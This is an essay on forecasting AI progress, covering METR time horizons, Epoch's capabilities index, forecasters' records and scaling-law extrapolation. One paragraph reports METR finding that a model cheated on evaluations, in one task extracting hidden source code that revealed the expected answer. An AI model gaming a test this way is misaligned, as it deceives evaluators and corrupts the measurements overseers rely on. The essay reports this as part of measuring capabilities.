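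A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human testers come to each task without background knowledge, so two hours of their time corresponds to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, the estimate for these newer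 models was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

In the latest update, on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

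| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, trend since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These differences greatly affect extrapolation. Starting from 50 minutes in March 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of about 6 hours in November 2026, compared with a working week of about 40 hours. METR had noticed in 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only a handful of models to judge from.

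Individual measurements are rough. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours and later lowered this to 12. It also warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had before the November update.

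The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that then determined the leading models' scores, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's measured horizon considerably. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models. Developers train their products for this kind of work, so progress on these tasks may be faster than progress in general.

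Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes.

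The tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer has to be able to mark them. In METR's original paper, models did much worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how the November update tested judgment directly. Models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend is therefore good evidence about self-contained technical tasks but much weaker evidence about open-ended ones.

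### Epoch's capabilities index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

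The index has no natural unit. A model that gains ten points does better on tests of a given difficulty, but the gain can't be read as a percentage increase in capability. A straight line on the index could correspond to steady or exponential growth in some other measure, such as task length. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

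Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. This was higher than expected from the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Other evidence suggests that the trend has steepened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of Anthropic in which METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

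Forecasters sometimes convert index scores into time horizons for models that METR has not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with OpenAI and Google data on research tasks that the companies' staff give to models. At 80 per cent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

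That is a serious objection to reading the horizon as the length of real work a model can take over. It is less clear that the trend itself is wrong. Staff may give a model tasks that are impossible or badly specified, and if more than a fifth of the short tasks are, no model can reach 80 per cent success at any length. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, and a constant share of impossible tasks would not obviously explain that.

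Epoch's own staff found a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How forecasters have done

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. What they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

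| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
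| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Todd's prediction of 6 hours for the METR horizon was better, and seemed on track in October.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, partly in the belief that there was a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas.

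*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, was one of the most aggressive forecasts of how fast AI capabilities would rise, and one of the most accurate. Events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace, but it underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

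Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would stay fast or return to the older pace. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. The second is that Todd thought of benchmark scores as rising by equal numbers of points. When scores are low, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent.

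FrontierMath scores rose from 40 to 94 per cent in nine months. The odds of a right answer therefore rose from 2:3 to nearly 16:1, which is more than a twentyfold increase, or between four and five doublings. The score can rise by only 6 more points because the test's scale ends at 100 per cent.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* records the same kind of error by a forecaster who had relied on METR's data. In early 2026, the forecaster's median estimate for the year-end 50 per cent horizon was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By November, the leading models were near the top of that range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

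### From the record to the next stretch of the trend

The record is good evidence against assuming that a recent acceleration will fade. Between early 2025 and late 2026, extending the faster trend gave better forecasts than averaging it with the older one. The record also counts against the view that company publicity made forecasters too optimistic.

The failure of these forecasts is weaker evidence than their number suggests. They covered the same 18 months and mostly shared an assumption about the pace of progress, so they were bound to fail together. Extending the recent trend would have been equally wrong in 2024, when the pace changed.

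The timing of the scoring also matters, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in April if a model has passed it by then, but cannot be proved too high until the year is over. Scoring in October therefore reveals underestimates before overestimates. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the annual revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may still prove too high.

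A good fit to the data so far is little evidence for or against a ceiling. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and later levels off, because it has observed no slowdown. With only the early part of a logistic curve, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The table shows three horizons that all start at one hour and at first double about once per period.

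| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 5 | 32 hours | 31 hours | 24 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 91 hours |

After five periods, the horizons are still within about a quarter of one another. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone spanned an elevenfold range.

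## What non-convergence does and does not imply for forecasting

The argument against extrapolation has two premises. The first is that forecasters can extend a trend only if the systems it describes approach a fixed endpoint. The second is that transformers do not approach one as they grow.

The second premise is unsettled for a limiting network. It is false for a loss that falls with every increase in size, because such a loss must approach some value. Researchers had found no ceiling on ability by late 2026, though larger models could still reach one.

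The argument is therefore most plausible when "endpoint" means a limiting network. But forecasters extrapolate curves of loss or ability, and a curve can be regular even if the networks it measures never converge.

### Prediction with and without a limit

A quantity that grows without bound can be easy to forecast. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no limit, but for large n the total after n terms is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.577. The total is 2.93 after 10 terms, 5.19 after 100 and 7.49 after 1,000. A forecaster who knew only these three numbers might assume that each further tenfold increase in n adds the same amount as the last, about 2.30. The forecast for a million terms would then be 14.38, and the true total is 14.39. The output scores of transformers under the standard parameterisation are similarly predictable, because they grow roughly as the square root of the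 width.

Forecasters can also use a relation before anyone has explained it. Simon and colleagues liken scaling laws to the empirical laws of physics, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Astronomers had Kepler's laws for more than half a century before Newton explained them.

Knowing that a limit exists is not enough for a forecast. A cup of tea at 80°C cools towards room temperature, but someone who knows neither that temperature nor how well the cup holds heat cannot say whether the tea will be at 75°C or 50°C in ten minutes. Three readings a minute apart would help more than a proof that the tea will eventually stop cooling. If they were 80°C, 76°C and 72.4°C, the second drop would be nine tenths of the first, and if that ratio held, the next reading would be about 69.2°C. Two convergent loss curves can likewise fit every run so far and still give different losses at larger scales.

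A forecast needs a relation between inputs and outcome that stays the same over the range being forecast. For loss, that relation depends on the training recipe, meaning the particular combination of architecture, data, optimiser and settings. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a company that builds coding models, used a new recipe to match the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. The reduction was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Anyone who had extended DeepSeek's curve could have been right about DeepSeek's recipe and still badly underestimated what a given amount of compute would soon achieve, even with a proof that DeepSeek's networks approach a limit.

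### What a proved limit would add

A proved limit would still be useful, because theory could supply constants that forecasters now have to fit. Suppose two otherwise identical networks with widths of 1,000 and 2,000 have losses of 3.0 and 2.9. The limiting loss is 2.80 if the distance to it is proportional to 1/width, but 2.66 if the distance is proportional to 1/√width. Without a theory, forecasters cannot tell from two runs which answer is right, and a third run would help them tell only if its loss had very little noise. The rates that theorists have proved so far hold the data and the number of training steps fixed, so they do not yet apply to the curves that developers extrapolate.

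Limits also help explain why settings such as the learning rate can carry over from small runs to large ones. This matters for forecasting because a curve fitted to well-tuned small models predicts a large model's loss only if the large model is also well tuned. If its learning rate is poor, its loss will be above the curve even if the scaling law is right.

The third benefit is early warning, because a developer can check a large run long before it ends if the normalised loss curves of all sizes coincide. Suppose the floor is 2.0, the forecast final loss is 2.5, and the excess loss of smaller models halfway through training was 1.2 times their final excess. The large run should then have a loss of 2.60 at halfway. A loss of 2.65 would suggest either a final loss of about 2.54 or a mistake in the settings that could still be corrected. Developers can already do this with curves that coincide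 in experiments. A proof would add the conditions under which the curves must coincide, so a developer would know whether a departure was a fault or an expected effect of size.

### "No endpoint means no ceiling"

A quantity can stay bounded without converging, as the alternating sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … does. Non-convergence therefore does not imply that ability will rise without limit, although some optimists infer that it does. Even a quantity that does rise without limit can rise too slowly to matter in practice.

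The better argument for this position is the record of past progress. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, makes the case most boldly: "Intelligence is now a function of compute." According to the speech, the compute used to train frontier models has grown a trillionfold in 15 years, abilities have improved predictably with it, and compute will grow another thousandfold in the next few years. Forecasters who expected progress to slow in 2025 and 2026 were mostly wrong, which also supports this position.

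The best reply is that progress could slow to less than half its pace even if ability has no ceiling and the scaling law holds. The speech describes improvement as log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. A trillionfold increase in 15 years is about 6.3-fold per year, and at that pace the next thousandfold increase would take just under four years. If the supply of chips and electricity allowed compute only to double each year, the same increase would take ten years.

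The argument from the record and this reply both depend on how much ability improves with each multiple of compute and how fast compute grows, not on whether transformers approach a fixed limit.

### "The curves describe loss, not ability"

In 2024, a common objection to extrapolation was that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word. Users care about what a model can do, and no comparable law predicted which new abilities would appear at the next scale. It is also impossible to tell from a smooth trend alone when it is about to end. Airliners got steadily faster for decades, then stopped around the 1970s, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier speeds alone.

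The strongest recent reply is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, which argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore proposes log-perplexity, another name for the loss, as a shared measure of progress, and published OpenAI's internal values. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

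The same figures also support the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from training after the next-token stage and from the move to models that reason before answering. The post also quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Such predictions are much harder than matching abilities to losses afterwards.

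*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the recent gain in open-weight models was independent of the loss. Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch's capabilities index to two quantities, the loss of the underlying base model and the release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points per year over the same era, so about 52 per cent of that pace, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent, was independent of the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

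Forecasts of performance on particular tasks have improved since 2024. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a law with two constants describes how benchmark accuracy rises with the training budget, for models of up to 17 billion parameters trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a method for forecasting the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the early part of its training, including its losses on individual tokens. The method's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, 44 per cent lower than with the usual logistic curves.

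So the objection is too strong for familiar benchmarks and a fixed training recipe. It still holds for abilities that no benchmark yet measures, which are often the ones people most want to forecast. Whether the loss converges doesn't affect the objection, because even if the loss were proven to approach a particular floor, predicting ability from loss would be just as uncertain.

### "The trend will outlive the transformer"

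A third view is that new methods take over when old ones stall, so the long-term trend continues whatever happens to transformers. Scott Alexander makes this case in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a reply to people who think human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm.

Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years should be expected to last about t more. The estimates match a simple formula:

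chance of waiting more than x years = t / (t + x)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. The table shows the formula's waiting times for the next advance of each size. Alexander gives the first two columns of these times, and the last follows from the same formula.

| Most recent advance | Age | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
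|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander thinks the real waits will be shorter because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI will increasingly help them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building larger models, and companies now have the computers to do that. Laboratories also have little reason to pursue a new paradigm while the current one works. If it stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and then progress would continue from the same level at the same rate.

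OpenAI's loss figures are good evidence for part of this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 the loss hardly changed, but abilities kept rising because developers had found other ways to improve their models. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

The best reply is that such successions are common but not guaranteed. When processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, manufacturers put several cores on each chip, and total computing power kept growing, but when airliners stopped getting faster, no new method restored the trend. The formula gives a one in four chance that the next advance as large as the transformer takes more than 27 years. There is also little evidence that a new paradigm would start at the level where the old one stopped. Reasoning models did because developers built them on top of existing language models, but a system with a different design might have to catch up first.

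This position doesn't depend on convergence at all. Transformers could approach a limit, a ceiling or neither, and Alexander's argument would be unchanged.

### "Transformers will stall and need replacing"

Several prominent researchers doubt that larger language models will be enough. The AI news outlet Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that has given way to an age of research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less certain and gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing.

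Their best argument is that today's systems need far more experience than people do. Learner drivers in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The AI that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. Language models have a related weakness in that they stop learning from what they do once developers fix their weights after training. LeCun's alternative is a system that predicts compressed descriptions of the world instead of individual words or pixels, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from trial and error without imitating human data. LeCun's company and Silver's have each raised more than $1 billion.

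Needing a lot of data makes an ability expensive but does not put it out of reach, and developers have so far been willing to pay. *Transformer* itself reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Language models have also done many things that sceptics expected them never to do, such as solving open problems in mathematics. The alternatives, meanwhile, are at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment will change), compares today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This counts against both an early replacement of the transformer and Alexander's expectation that a successor could take over within months.

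Stalling would itself be a form of convergence, because ability would level off near some value. The argument that transformers will stall because they approach no endpoint therefore uses "endpoint" in two senses, first for a level of ability and then for a limiting network. LeCun and Sutskever don't make that argument. Their case is about what this kind of training can teach a model, and a proof that transformers have a limiting network wouldn't strengthen or weaken it.

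### How to forecast without knowing the endpoint

A forecaster should begin by naming the inputs and a quantity that someone can later measure, such as the loss on a specific set of held-out text, for a specific recipe, at 20 tokens per parameter, as compute grows. "AI progress" is too vague to measure, and a forecast of it can shift between loss, benchmarks and economic effects without anyone noticing.

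The next step is to fit the curve on smaller runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* compares more than 1,000 fitted scaling laws and finds that forecasts are considerably more accurate when the fit uses intermediate losses from each run as well as final ones. It also finds that models close in size to the target are usually the most informative, but because losses vary between random seeds, several small models can be more useful than one large one. Bu and colleagues also use the whole of each run, estimating a single exponent from all the checkpoints together.

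The largest available run should be left out of the fit to serve as a test. The test is most convincing when the forecaster publishes the forecast in advance. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss only after the model was finished. Marin, an open research project, has since publicly registered forecasts before the results were in. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of its models, the project predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens to within 0.2 per cent. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run.

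An error of 0.2 per cent in the loss matters more the closer the loss is to its floor. If the loss were 2.25 and the floor 1.80, for example, the error would be 1 per cent of the excess loss. With a compute exponent of 0.15, that corresponds to an error of about 7 per cent in the compute needed to reach a given loss, which is still small for a 300-fold extrapolation.

Marin also forecasts benchmark scores. It first predicts a smooth quantity, such as the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, then converts it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. Below about 10^21 operations of training compute, the probabilities improve steadily while accuracy stays near the level of guessing, so a forecaster who looked only at accuracy would see no trend to extend.

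Comparing several types of curve shows how much a forecast depends on the formula. Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses of 3.00, 2.62 and 2.35, and a held-out run with 1,000 units has a loss of 2.16. The table shows what three curves predict. The power law with a floor passes through all three fitted runs, and the other two curves pass through the last two.

| Compute | Power law with a floor | Power law without a floor | Straight line in the logarithm of compute |
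|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured loss 2.16) | 2.16 | 2.11 | 2.08 |
| 1 million | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.27 |

The held-out run favours the power law with a floor. Without that test, the forecasts for a million units would range over 0.59 nats. In practice, more than one curve often passes the test. The spread between their forecasts is then a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because the true curve may have a shape that nobody tried.

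The interval around a forecast should also widen the further the forecast extrapolates. If the exponent is uncertain by ±0.005, the predicted excess loss is uncertain by about 1 per cent after a tenfold extrapolation, 3.5 per cent after a thousandfold one and 7 per cent after a millionfold one. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the formula is right. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, show that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when the forecast goes beyond the fitted range of compute. The usual calculation assumes that the type of curve is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve, and neither assumption is safe outside that range.

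One remedy is to measure how the errors grow by fitting only the smallest runs, predicting runs that are 10, 30 and 100 times larger, and recording each error. An interval for a run 1,000 times larger should then be wider than the errors at 100 times. The errors can go in either direction. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, and the model finished with a lower loss.

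These intervals don't allow for new recipes, so longer forecasts need separate assumptions about compute, recipes and later training. For instance, if compute grows fourfold per year and better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of three, effective compute grows twelvefold, but only fourfold if recipes stop improving. Ivanov's figures allow a similar split for ability. If the recent pattern continued, the best open-weight models would gain about 13 points a year on Epoch's index, but only about 7 if their base models stopped getting better at predicting text.
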